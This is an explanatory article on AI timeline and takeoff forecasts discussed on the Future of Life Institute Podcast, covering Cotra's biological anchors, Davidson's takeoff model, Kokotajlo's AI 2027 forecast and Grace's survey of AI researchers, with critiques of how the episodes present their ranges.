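# AI timelines and takeoff on the Future of Life Institute Podcast

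## The podcast and its first detailed forecast

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually pair it with a view on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating part of human work to automating all of it, or beyond. Neither subject has a settled science. Some forecasters extrapolate the growth of computing power, while others poll researchers or look at interest rates. Since 2022, forecasters using each approach have explained their work at length on the Future of Life Institute Podcast.

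Gus Docker hosts the podcast, as Lucas Perry did before him. Its publisher is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2025 the podcast page of the Future of Life Institute also advertised more than $100,000 in prizes for digital media spreading the ideas of *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the institute's own Anthony Aguirre, and grants for drawing the public into a movement for safe AI. A publisher with that mission has some interest in listeners finding short timelines credible, though it has given doubters plenty of airtime too. The main interviews on timelines and takeoff are these:

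- October 2022: Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, on her "biological anchors" forecast
- September 2023: Tom Davidson, on a model of how fast takeoff would go
- March 2024: Katja Grace, on a survey of AI researchers
- March 2025: Ege Erdil, on GATE, an economic model of automation
- August 2025: Benjamin Todd, on preparing for AGI
- September 2025: Basil Halperin, on what financial markets imply about timelines
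- First half of 2026: Ryan Kidd, on AGI timelines among other things, and Peter Wildeford, on methods for forecasting AI progress (both on the episode list that the Future of Life Institute had online in June 2026)

### Why the dates do not compare directly

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the best-known milestone and the one with the least settled definition. Davidson uses the term for AI that can do all cognitive tasks as well as human experts. OpenAI sets a lower bar, requiring autonomous systems that beat humans at most economically valuable work. Cotra quoted OpenAI's definition in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 while disputing a claim that Claude Opus 4.5 already met it. She told the podcast 80,000 Hours about a panel whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. About seven of the ten speakers expected AGI by 2030, but eight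 then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When Cotra pressed them on this, they retreated to a much weaker definition of AGI.

Cotra uses the term "transformative AI" for AI that could speed up economic growth about tenfold, roughly as the industrial revolution did. By her figures, growth rose from about 0.1% a year before that revolution to about 1% after it. It is now 2 to 3%, so transformative AI would raise it to 20 to 30%. The definition doesn't specify how the system works internally or whether it is one program or many.

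People use "transformative AI" to mean different things. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Wiblin (2026) interviewed in July, has a median forecast of 2038, meaning he gives it a 50% chance of arriving by then. Cotra's median in 2022 was 2040, but she was forecasting tenfold economic growth, while Ord is forecasting AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the pace of scientific progress.

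A forecast can vary widely with the choice of event, even when the forecaster and the deadline stay the same. In January 2026, Cotra gave her chances in Planned Obsolescence for four events by the end of that year. She gave 10% to the near-full automation of AI research, 5% to AI that outdoes the world's leading expert in every field, 2.5% to AI that could sustain itself if all humans died, and 0.5% to an irrecoverable loss of human control. Someone who reported any one of these as her chance of "powerful AI in 2026" could be off by a factor of twenty. Likewise, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Six milestones for AI automation* that a change of definition can easily double or triple the median date range for a person whose timeline is a few years.

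Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, gave the classic definition of takeoff as the time from AGI to superintelligence, but called both terms "very slippery". She suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI very soon but think it will take a very long time to change the physical world.

### From a brain to a date

Cotra wrote her report on biological anchors in 2020 and explained it to Docker in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022). According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model and GATE use her method to set their training requirement, the assumed amount of computation needed to train AI that can automate the relevant work.

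The unit of computation throughout is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP per second measures a computer's speed, and total FLOP measures the size of a training run.

The method starts by treating the human brain as a computer. Cotra's colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra explained the reasoning in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. She said that a synapse fires about once a second and that each firing is equivalent to one to ten operations. Activity inside neurons adds little, because there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. Many people find this too simple for such a mysterious organ, and Cotra put the uncertainty at a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

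The brain is a useful benchmark for machines because evolution spent a very long time selecting for brains that do more on less energy, so engineers will probably not beat it by a wide margin. They often do worse. A camera, for example, is bulkier than an eye and produces a less sharp image. Starting from the brain, Cotra divided by perhaps 10 because a transformative model need not do everything a person does, then multiplied by about 100 because human designs are less efficient. The result was a model ten times the size of the brain, or 10^16 FLOP per second, if someone had to build it in 2020.

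Earlier forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had more or less stopped here, and asked when a computer as powerful as the brain would be cheap. Cotra also estimated how much computation it would take to find the right program to run on it. Modern AI developers do this by training a model on examples, and the computation required depends on the model's size and on how long each example takes to show whether the model did well. By a naive estimate, training takes 3,600 times as much computation if feedback arrives after an hour instead of a second. Different assumptions of this kind gave Cotra three central estimates, from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. Three further anchors widened the range, and the highest estimates came close to the total computation done by evolution. Together, the estimates covered about 22 orders of magnitude, so an error of two orders of magnitude in the brain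 estimate is minor by comparison.

In the last step, Cotra converted FLOP into a year by extrapolating the falling price of hardware, the growth of spending on training, and the improvement of algorithms. Forecasters often account for better algorithms by using effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If algorithms now need a tenth of the computation they needed in 2020 for the same result, a training run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 10^26 in 2020 terms. Because growth is exponential, a wide range of compute requirements can yield a usable range of dates. The central estimates differ by a factor of ten million, but if affordable effective compute grew tenfold a year (a figure chosen only for illustration), seven years would separate them.

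The result was a 50% chance that the computation for training a brain-sized model would be affordable by 2050. Cotra used this forecast about computation as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI, but acknowledged that a collection of specialised systems might be transformative sooner and that a shortage of data or training environments might cause delays.

### Ten years sooner

By the time Cotra spoke to Docker, she had moved her median to 2040, mainly because she now required less of a useful AI. In 2020 she had given a lot of weight to the idea that such an AI must learn new things as efficiently as a person does, and training for that skill takes a lot of compute because the feedback comes late. Two years later she thought an AI could do without that skill if it was very good at programming. Code is plentiful, and tests quickly show whether it works. An AI like this, having memorised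 far more than any programmer, could then speed up AI research. If ten years of research remained and AI made research ten times faster, the work would take one year.

She had also treated her three trends as fixed, although they reinforce one another. Early products make money, which attracts investors, who pay for more researchers and chips.

The revision rests mainly on the first reason, which is a judgment about what kind of AI suffices and is based on no new measurement of brains or chips. This makes the revision hard for outsiders to check. But the judgment has held up better than the rest of the argument, since programming did become the first field in which AI took over much of AI developers' work.

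### A check that ignores the details

Cotra thought it healthy to compare a detailed model with a crude one, and her crudest was a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace for events that have never happened. One adds an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to the record before working out the odds. Ten heads in a row then give a chance of 11/12 for another head and 1/12 for tails. (In the interview Cotra attached the 11/12 to tails, evidently a slip.)

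Now let each year of AI research be a toss. After 70 years without transformative AI, the chance of another year without it is 71/72, then 72/73 for the year after, and so on. Multiply N of these fractions together and almost everything cancels, which leaves 71/(71+N). The chance of success within N years is therefore

N/(71+N)

or 22% for 20 years, 30% for 30 years and about 50% for 70 years. Someone who thinks that only the last 50 years of research count, a variant Cotra mentioned, would replace 71 with 51 and get 28% for 20 years.

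The rule uses only the fact that transformative AI hasn't happened yet. It counts a year with a handful of researchers as much as a year with many thousands, so there is a fair case for adjusting its estimates upwards. Cotra's 2020 forecast gave 50% where the rule gives 30%, and she did not consider that a large gap. Her 2022 forecast widened it, giving 50% by 2040 against about 20% from the rule. By then her forecast rested mostly on the detailed model and her judgment about programming.

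### Cotra's dates in 2026

Cotra now works at METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Her dates have come much closer, but they are for different events from her earlier dates of 2050 and then 2040, which were for a tenfold rise in growth. In the 80,000 Hours interview, published in February 2026, she expected AI that beats the best human experts at any task one can do remotely from a computer "probably in the early 2030s". She thought such systems could be running the factories that make their own chips within a year or two after that.

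In April, Cotra split the automation of AI research into three stages. At "adequacy", research would continue slowly if every human left. At "parity", losing the AIs would hurt research more than losing the humans, and at "supremacy", the humans would only get in the way. In Planned Obsolescence, she expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year, which puts parity at around 2030. She gives better than even odds that AI will be able to keep itself going without people within ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median of 50 years for the same event, because in his experience machines in the physical world always take longer than expected.

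She has publicly checked her shorter-range forecasts against results. In January she guessed that by December the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error, and in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026) she raised her guess to more than 100 hours but left her 10% probability for fully automated AI research unchanged. In August, in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged that AI was reaching her test tasks 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. In November Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from a METR investigation that progress at Anthropic already appeared to be twice as fast as it had ever been before AI contributed much to the research. She wrote that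 if such acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", which is a conditional extrapolation rather than her median forecast.

### Four questions to put to an interview

To use a forecast, listeners need to know which event the guest is predicting, how wide the range of dates is, what the forecast depends on, and whether the guest has since changed it.

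In her 2022 interview, Cotra clearly defined the event she was forecasting within the first few minutes. She was predicting when developers would have AI that would bring tenfold growth if they sold it freely, whether or not they chose to.

The episode's main omission is the forecast's range. Docker asked for the numbers and got two medians, plus a remark that the report had put significant probability on earlier dates. Neither Docker nor Cotra gave a year for a 10% or a 90% chance. On AXRP, Cotra had volunteered the 22 orders of magnitude and said that people should still be very uncertain after reading her report. She also told Docker that the date was conceptually a "soft upper bound", since people would get there either by brute-force training or by something cleverer and cheaper. Yet she treated it as a median, because things are difficult and forecasts of this type had tended to run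 early. The two descriptions are compatible only if the possibility of a cleverer method, which would make the date earlier, roughly cancels out the reasons to expect delay. She didn't estimate the size of either effect, so the 50% rests on her judgment as much as on the model.

Docker was better at drawing out the conditions on Cotra's forecast, mostly by asking what could go wrong. Cotra's report had given an 80% probability to the assumption that training some very large model would be enough. She said a shortage of training data was one of the few obstacles that could shift her forecast a lot, although developers could pay experts to produce more data or let models generate their own by playing games and proving theorems. She was less worried about slow experiments and regulators, because so much of the economy is digital and lightly regulated. She explained her revision from 2050 to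 2040 in detail, but information about any later revisions has to come from her newsletter.

All of this is in the transcript, which the Future of Life Institute publishes on the episode's page. The top of that page has only one sentence, to the effect that Cotra discusses forecasting transformative AI, and a list of chapter titles. The list includes "Which year will we get transformative AI?" at 20 minutes and 6 seconds, but doesn't give the year.

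## The case for a takeoff within a few years

Cotra's method gives a date by which developers could afford to train transformative AI. It is less informative about the years just before that date, when AI can already do much of people's work and its developers can use it to build the next version. Tom Davidson, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, as Cotra did, built a model of those years and discussed it with Docker in the Future of Life Institute's *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023). The episode's page has a short description and chapter titles but no transcript, so the argument below comes from the report behind the episode, Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), and from his May 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours.

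### From a fifth of the work to all of it

Davidson's takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that employers would profit from automating the task and could do it within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not they do. AI at the starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Davidson calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and by 50% the world might already be changing drastically.

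He measured the distance between the two points in effective compute. His median estimate of the training requirement for AGI, based on the biological anchors, was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He guessed that AI able to do 20% of the tasks would need 10^32 FLOP. The gap is four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for the size of this gap is weak. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, would cross the gap. Data on human brains suggest a smaller gap. A 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 more IQ points. If that relation held up to a brain ten times as large, the gain would be about 120 points, which he thought would be enough to cross the gap with one or two orders of magnitude more training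 computation. But the gap could exceed five orders of magnitude if AI can learn some jobs only by practising tasks that last months.

The speed of the crossing depends on the trends Cotra extrapolated in algorithms, hardware prices and spending on training. For example, a gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years to cross at half an order a year, roughly the rate Davidson expected from human effort alone, but only about three years at 1.3 orders a year.

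The case for a faster takeoff rests on feedback. Each tenfold rise in effective compute lets AI take over more tasks. This raises output, which increases spending on chips and training. AI also takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms, so each dollar buys more effective compute and the next tenfold rise comes sooner.

Davidson's model puts a size on the gain. If AI automates a share x of tasks, people can move to the remaining ones, and output rises by a factor of at least

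1/(1−x)

as long as the AIs match the output of the people they replace. If AIs are far more numerous than those people were, output rises further, until the work that only humans can do holds it back. With Davidson's best guess about the strength of that bottleneck, the upper limit is the cube of the same factor. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, and automating half of them by between 2 and 8. The same reasoning applies to research, with research done per year in place of output.

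In Davidson's full simulation with his best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about 12 years without any help from AI and about five years with it. He then ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs and got a median of three years. One reason for the drop from five to three is that AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. The other is that he redrew any inputs which implied that the AI of the time could already automate more than 1% of the economy, and this cut the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI, a research group that coded the model, also published *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, where readers can enter their own numbers.

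The middle 80% of the simulations gave takeoffs lasting 0.8 to 12.5 years. Davidson widened this range by eye to between 0.3 and 20 years, keeping the median at three. He wanted more room for sudden jumps at the fast end and practical delays at the slow end.

Davidson described a faster takeoff in conversation than in his report. Good Ventures' *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world* quotes him from the 80,000 Hours interview as suggesting that AI able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks might already do 40 or 50% of those in AI research. Going from there to 100% could take a single year, with a jump like the one from chimps to humans. "I think that's kind of the default, really," he said. The table in his report gives a takeoff of one year or less only a little over a 20% chance. The report also gives a good reason to distrust the comparison with brains, since AI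 may be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. A limited AI could then automate a lot of work long before AGI, which would widen the gap between the two.

Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so the chips used for training could immediately run many copies. With his central figures of 10^36 FLOP for training and 10^16 FLOP per second for running, one training run uses enough computation to run about three trillion copies for a year. He gave 80,000 Hours a more cautious figure of 100 million copies at first. He thought the copies would increase the mental work going into software more than tenfold, and that the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency after AGI would take a month or less, compared with about a year for human researchers.

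The resulting takeoff is fast but not sudden. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, a continuous but terrifying slope.

### The bottlenecks Davidson grants

The supply of machines and buildings limits what AIs can do, however many there are. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would raise world output only about sixfold, although they might speed up chip research a hundredfold. A shortage of computing time for experiments could also slow the AIs' software research.

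His model also leaves out several delays. It assumes that AIs are deployed as soon as they are developed and that workers move instantly from automated tasks to the remaining ones, and it omits the work of gathering data and building training environments. Davidson thought these delays would make takeoff about 30% longer in general. He expected less delay inside AI companies, where there are few regulations and no distrustful customers.

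The history of games worried Davidson more. AI took decades to get from amateur to champion level at chess, Go and draughts, so a model in which it crosses the human range in most valuable work within ten years needs justification. His possible answers include that progress is faster with machine learning than with older methods, and that ability varies less among people who are paid to do a job. He did not consider the question settled and said it was very important to investigate further.

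### "Hard to avoid AGI by 2060"

This section takes its title from a chapter late in the podcast episode. The report starts from the premise that AI can speed up research long before it reaches AGI. Even if AGI requires an enormous amount of training, AI that adds trillions of dollars to output may require much less, and the money and research it brings would hasten AGI. AGI would probably arrive after 2060 only if its training requirement were very high and the gap between the two requirements were narrow, so that useful AI arrived hardly any earlier than AGI. For a given AGI training requirement, a wider gap means a slower takeoff but earlier AGI.

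Davidson worked through three cases, which put full automation in 2038 for a requirement of 10^33 FLOP and a gap of three orders of magnitude, 2044 for 10^36 FLOP and four orders, and 2050 for 10^39 FLOP and six orders. Each thousandfold increase in the requirement, together with a wider gap, delayed full automation by only six years.

Davidson's simulations support the chapter title less firmly. Their median year for full automation was 2043, ten years before the median from biological anchors, but a fifth of them reached it after 2070 and at least a tenth did not reach it before 2100. The chance of avoiding AGI until 2060 was therefore above 20% in the model. These figures depend heavily on the training requirement, which he ranked as the most important input for takeoff speed. When he lowered its median to 10^31, the median year for full automation became 2034 and takeoff shrank to 1.7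 years.

### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

Daniel Kokotajlo forecasts a similarly fast takeoff using a different method. He is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, and he discussed it with Docker in the Future of Life Institute's *Why the AI Race Ends in Disaster (with Daniel Kokotajlo)*, released on 3 July 2025. His forecast is not independent of Davidson's. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post about his own model, Davidson credits Kokotajlo with writing most of the section that explains the framework.

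In Kokotajlo's account, takeoff starts with a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the job of an AI company's best programmer, but faster, and is cheap enough to run as many copies. It ends with superintelligence, which is better than the best humans at everything. He told Docker that the best guess for the time between the two was about a year.

Kokotajlo's feedback loop runs mostly inside one company, whereas Davidson's runs partly through the whole economy. Kokotajlo expects AI companies to train their systems for AI research before training them for other professions, so most of the economy would look much as it does now until superintelligence arrived. He also leaves out any growth in the number of chips. When Docker asked whether computing power would be a bottleneck, Kokotajlo argued that much better algorithms could run on existing hardware, because the mathematician John von Neumann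 had a small brain that learned from little data. The example shows that such algorithms are possible, but not how long it would take to find them.

To estimate the time, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland use what they call the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI's help than without it. If a company gets as far in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. A multiplier of 2,000 means that human researchers taking over at that point would need 2,000 times as long for the next step. It doesn't mean that every current trend runs 2,000 times faster, since a measure such as training efficiency would soon hit diminishing returns.

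In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) first guessed how long humans alone would need to get from each milestone to the next with a fixed supply of chips. They then divided those times by a multiplier that rises along the way. Their forecast assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario.

| Milestone | Median date (80% interval) | Time for humans alone to reach the next milestone (80% interval) | Multiplier |
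|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 15% chance of no time at all; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | – | 2,000 |

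The 19 years between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher shrink to about nine months when divided by 25, and to about four weeks when divided by 250. The multiplier rises from 25 to 250 over this stretch. If it grows by the same percentage with each step of progress, the whole stretch takes about three and a half months, close to the four months between the two dates in the table.

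Both numbers in the division are guesses. For the multiplier of 5, Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that a superhuman coder would speed up the writing of code about a hundredfold, while researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. If coding took 80% of a project, making it 100 times faster would speed up the project only 4.8 times. If it took half, the project would go just under twice as fast. The critique *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* adds up the human-only times to well over a century and calls the explanation for the 95 years too confusing to interpret.

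Kokotajlo told Docker that it is "impossible not to have some subjective guesses" in a model of this kind, because nobody has enough evidence to pin the answer down. He trusts his intuitions about the pace of ordinary science somewhat more, since they draw on decades of experience, but he wouldn't put too much weight on them either. In December 2025, he and Lifland added a disclaimer to the forecast making the same point. The uncertainty is also clear from an 80% interval that runs from 2.4 to a million years.

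The length of takeoff matters to Kokotajlo because it affects who has time to react. He asked Docker to imagine superintelligence arriving on 1 January 2029. If the superhuman coder came only two months earlier, the president might not learn that AI had taken over the research until superintelligence already existed. With several years between the two, rival companies would see the lines on their graphs bend upwards, whistleblowers could come forward and the public could debate it. He thinks most people in government and at the companies are planning for the slower case.

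### Later estimates

Davidson's later work focuses on whether better software alone could drive an explosion. In his 2023 model, each doubling of cumulative research effort produced about 1.25 doublings of software quality. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, each doubling of software quality doubles the AI workforce, while cumulative effort has to grow only 1.74 times to produce the next doubling. Each doubling therefore takes about 87% as long as the one before, and progress keeps accelerating. If the 1.25 figure were below 1, each doubling would take longer than the last and the explosion would die out.

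In 2023 Davidson thought an explosion of this kind was more likely than not once AGI existed, unless hard-to-run experiments prevented it. He returned to the question in 2025 with Daniel Eth, in work he discusses in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. That question is narrower than the one behind his three-year median, which also assumed more chips and money. He came back to Docker's podcast in July 2025 to discuss AI-enabled coups, in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025).

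Kokotajlo has changed his dates often and in both directions. Lifland recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that 2027, the year in the scenario's title, was close to Kokotajlo's median when he started writing. By publication, the companion forecast *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* put 2027 among the most likely years, but its three overall medians were 2028, 2030 and 2033. Three months later, Kokotajlo told Docker that 2028, "maybe even 2029", was a better guess for when things would start to happen.

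At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model with one that put the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the project expected less help from AI before that point. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone, the "automated coder", was late 2029. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it earlier, to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if doing so meant laying off all its human software engineers. This is a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder, so dates from the old and new models aren't exactly comparable.

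The next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened the timelines slightly again. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, a speed-up of 2, and that the amount by which the speed-up exceeded 1 was doubling every five months. He estimated that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. He also judged that events were moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace. At that rate the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. He found the agreement between his methods reassuring, though he had chosen most of the inputs himself.

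The updated model forecasts a somewhat slower takeoff. The earlier version left out the time that developers need to retrain an AI after finding a better algorithm, and including that time made the fastest takeoffs less likely. Lifland still expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts, because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and manufacturing. All these dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it down.

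### How the two episodes present their forecasts

The chapter titles on Davidson's episode page make it fairly clear what event he is forecasting. One is "From 20% to 100% automation". Another, "AI takeoff in 3 years", gives his median without its range, and a casual reader could easily take it to mean that takeoff would happen by 2026. His report gave a 10% chance of takeoff taking less than four months and a 10% chance of it taking more than 20 years. Three titles mention bottlenecks, so the page at least indicates that the forecast has conditions. Nothing on the page points to his later work.

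Docker's interview with Kokotajlo has a full transcript and definitions of its milestones, although Kokotajlo couldn't recall all the figures and sent listeners to the website for them. He said that takeoff could go five times faster than a year or "several times slower". The fast end agrees with the published forecast, whose 80% interval starts three months after the superhuman coder. At the slow end, a listener would expect a few years at most, but the published interval runs past 2100, more than 70 times the best guess.

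Docker examined the forecast's assumptions better when he asked what would show that the world was not on the path of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo said that slower progress on benchmarks of long, independent programming work would lengthen his timelines "dramatically". He added that AI might master such tests and still fail at work that is harder to check, though he thought this less likely.

He also volunteered that his dates had moved to 2028 or 2029, but only in the last minute of a 70-minute conversation, when Docker asked what his organisation would do next. Neither the Future of Life Institute's description of the episode nor the last chapter title, "Iterative forecasting", mentions the change.

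## What thousands of AI researchers forecast

Cotra, Davidson and Kokotajlo each built a model and filled its gaps with their own judgement, whereas Katja Grace gathers other people's. Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She discussed the 2023 survey with Docker in the Future of Life Institute's *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers* (2024). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, presents that survey's results and appeared in an academic journal in October 2025.

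The researchers who ran the survey wrote to everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They offered each person $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. In October 2023, 2,778 people replied, 15% of those with a working address. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents. To keep the questionnaire short, the researchers gave each person a random selection of the questions.

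Two milestones matter most for timelines. High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when machines can do the same for every occupation. For both, respondents had to judge whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

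### From many answers to one date

Each respondent paired three probabilities with numbers of years. Half of them received the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and filled in how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half received the numbers of years and filled in the probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points to estimate that person's probability for any year. They then took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year.

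The researchers averaged people's probabilities for each year. Averaging the dates would have been simpler, but some people answered "never", which the researchers recorded as 100 million years. These answers raised the mean for a 50% chance of full automation to about 784,000 years. In an average of probabilities, a "never" counts as zero for each year, which limits its effect.

Averaging people's probabilities produces a wide forecast when they disagree, even if each of them is confident. Suppose Ann gives a milestone a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2040, while Ben gives it 10% by 2060, 50% by 2080 and 90% by 2100. Their average probability is about 45% in 2040 and 55% in 2060. The combined 50% date therefore falls between those years, when Ann is almost sure the milestone has passed and Ben is almost sure it hasn't. The combined forecast takes about 60 years to go from 10%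 to 90%, compared with 10 years for Ann and 40 for Ben.

The real respondents disagreed about as much. Tom Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the data for AI Impacts and pooled the answers on HLMI and full automation. A quarter of the answers gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. On full automation by 2080 or 2100, respondents split into one cluster near zero and another near certainty. The original paper's charts show a narrow band around the average curve. The band is narrow because a large sample gives a precise estimate of the average, but a casual reader could mistake it for agreement among respondents.

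### The results

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labour, 50% chance | about 2137 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the roughly 14 months to October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey's larger sample doesn't explain the change, because respondents from the two conferences also surveyed in 2022 gave nearly the same dates as the rest. Forecasts for narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the 32 tasks in both surveys they moved later.

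The HLMI date was fairly close to other forecasts of the time. Cotra's median was 2040, and the forecasting group Samotsvety gave 2043. The 2116 date for full automation was far later than any comparable forecast that Grace and colleagues list.

### Why similar questions get different dates

Respondents put 69 years between machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people and machines being able to do every job. The gap exceeded 60 years in the two earlier surveys as well. Yet the two milestones should arrive close together, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every job.

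Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they point to differences in how they asked. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before forecasting full automation, respondents had to estimate when four particular jobs would be automated and then think of a job that would be among the last to go, which probably brought hard cases to mind. The most common category for these last jobs was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, ahead of science and healthcare. Respondents may have known the difficulties of their own work best, but it was still a poor guess, given how early AI took over programming.

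The forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for a year or a probability. Respondents asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance gave a median answer of 20 years away. Others were asked for the chance of HLMI within a given number of years, and their median answer was only 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. After fitting and averaging, the 50% date was 2040 for the first group and 2057 for the second. The published 2047 combines the two. One possible explanation for the gap is that asking for the 50% year assumes there is one, while someone asked for a probability can easily answer zero.

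The drop since 2022 remains despite this problem. Even the group with the later forecast expected HLMI in 34 years, compared with 37 years for all respondents combined in the 2022 survey.

Adamczewski treats HLMI and full automation as two wordings of one question and gives them equal weight. He also takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean, and uses curves that pass through all three points each person gave, which the gamma curve often misses. He gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling the two questions changes the result a great deal, and he is only moderately confident that it's an improvement. He has "very low" confidence in the switch to medians. The better curves hardly change the result.

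He argues for pooling partly because of how people use the survey. Among 20 papers citing it, he found seven that reported either milestone. Six of the seven gave only HLMI, the earlier date, and none gave only full automation. A single figure would prevent this selective reporting. But if both questions describe the same event, the 69-year gap mostly reflects how unsettled the respondents' views were, and a date in the middle is no better founded. His other recommendation is easier to accept. He suggests quoting two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, and leaving out the median.

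A cruder calculation supports the earlier date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area of AI had covered since they entered it. If progress continued at the same average rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, close to the survey's 24 years for HLMI and far from its 93 for full automation. Most respondents thought progress had sped up during their careers, which would make the date earlier still. But AI could reach human level in most of these areas without reaching it at everything.

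### After human-level AI

Respondents also considered an argument for an intelligence explosion. According to the argument, if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up further research, and technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

Other answers suggest a slower takeoff. The median respondent put the chance of dramatically faster technological progress at 20% two years after HLMI and 80% after 30 years. The median chances of AI vastly better than humans at every profession were 10% and 60% over the same periods. Davidson, by contrast, expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI.

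The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *AI Impacts Survey* that the 10% figure makes no sense, because HLMI already beats people at everything and a machine built so differently from a brain would be unlikely to beat them by only a little. The respondents' answer is somewhat defensible, since HLMI might pass people narrowly on the hardest tasks and then improve slowly. But that scenario is strained, because machines already far outdo people at the tasks they have mastered.

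Docker's interview has a chapter on sudden jumps, or "discontinuous progress", which Grace had investigated in 2021 with Kokotajlo and others. The paper reports no question about such jumps, and its closest evidence is about acceleration. In the survey, 60% of respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and 17% said the first half. The median respondent had worked in the area for five years, so the answers cover a short period, and steady acceleration would produce the same answers as a jump.

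The median estimate of the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

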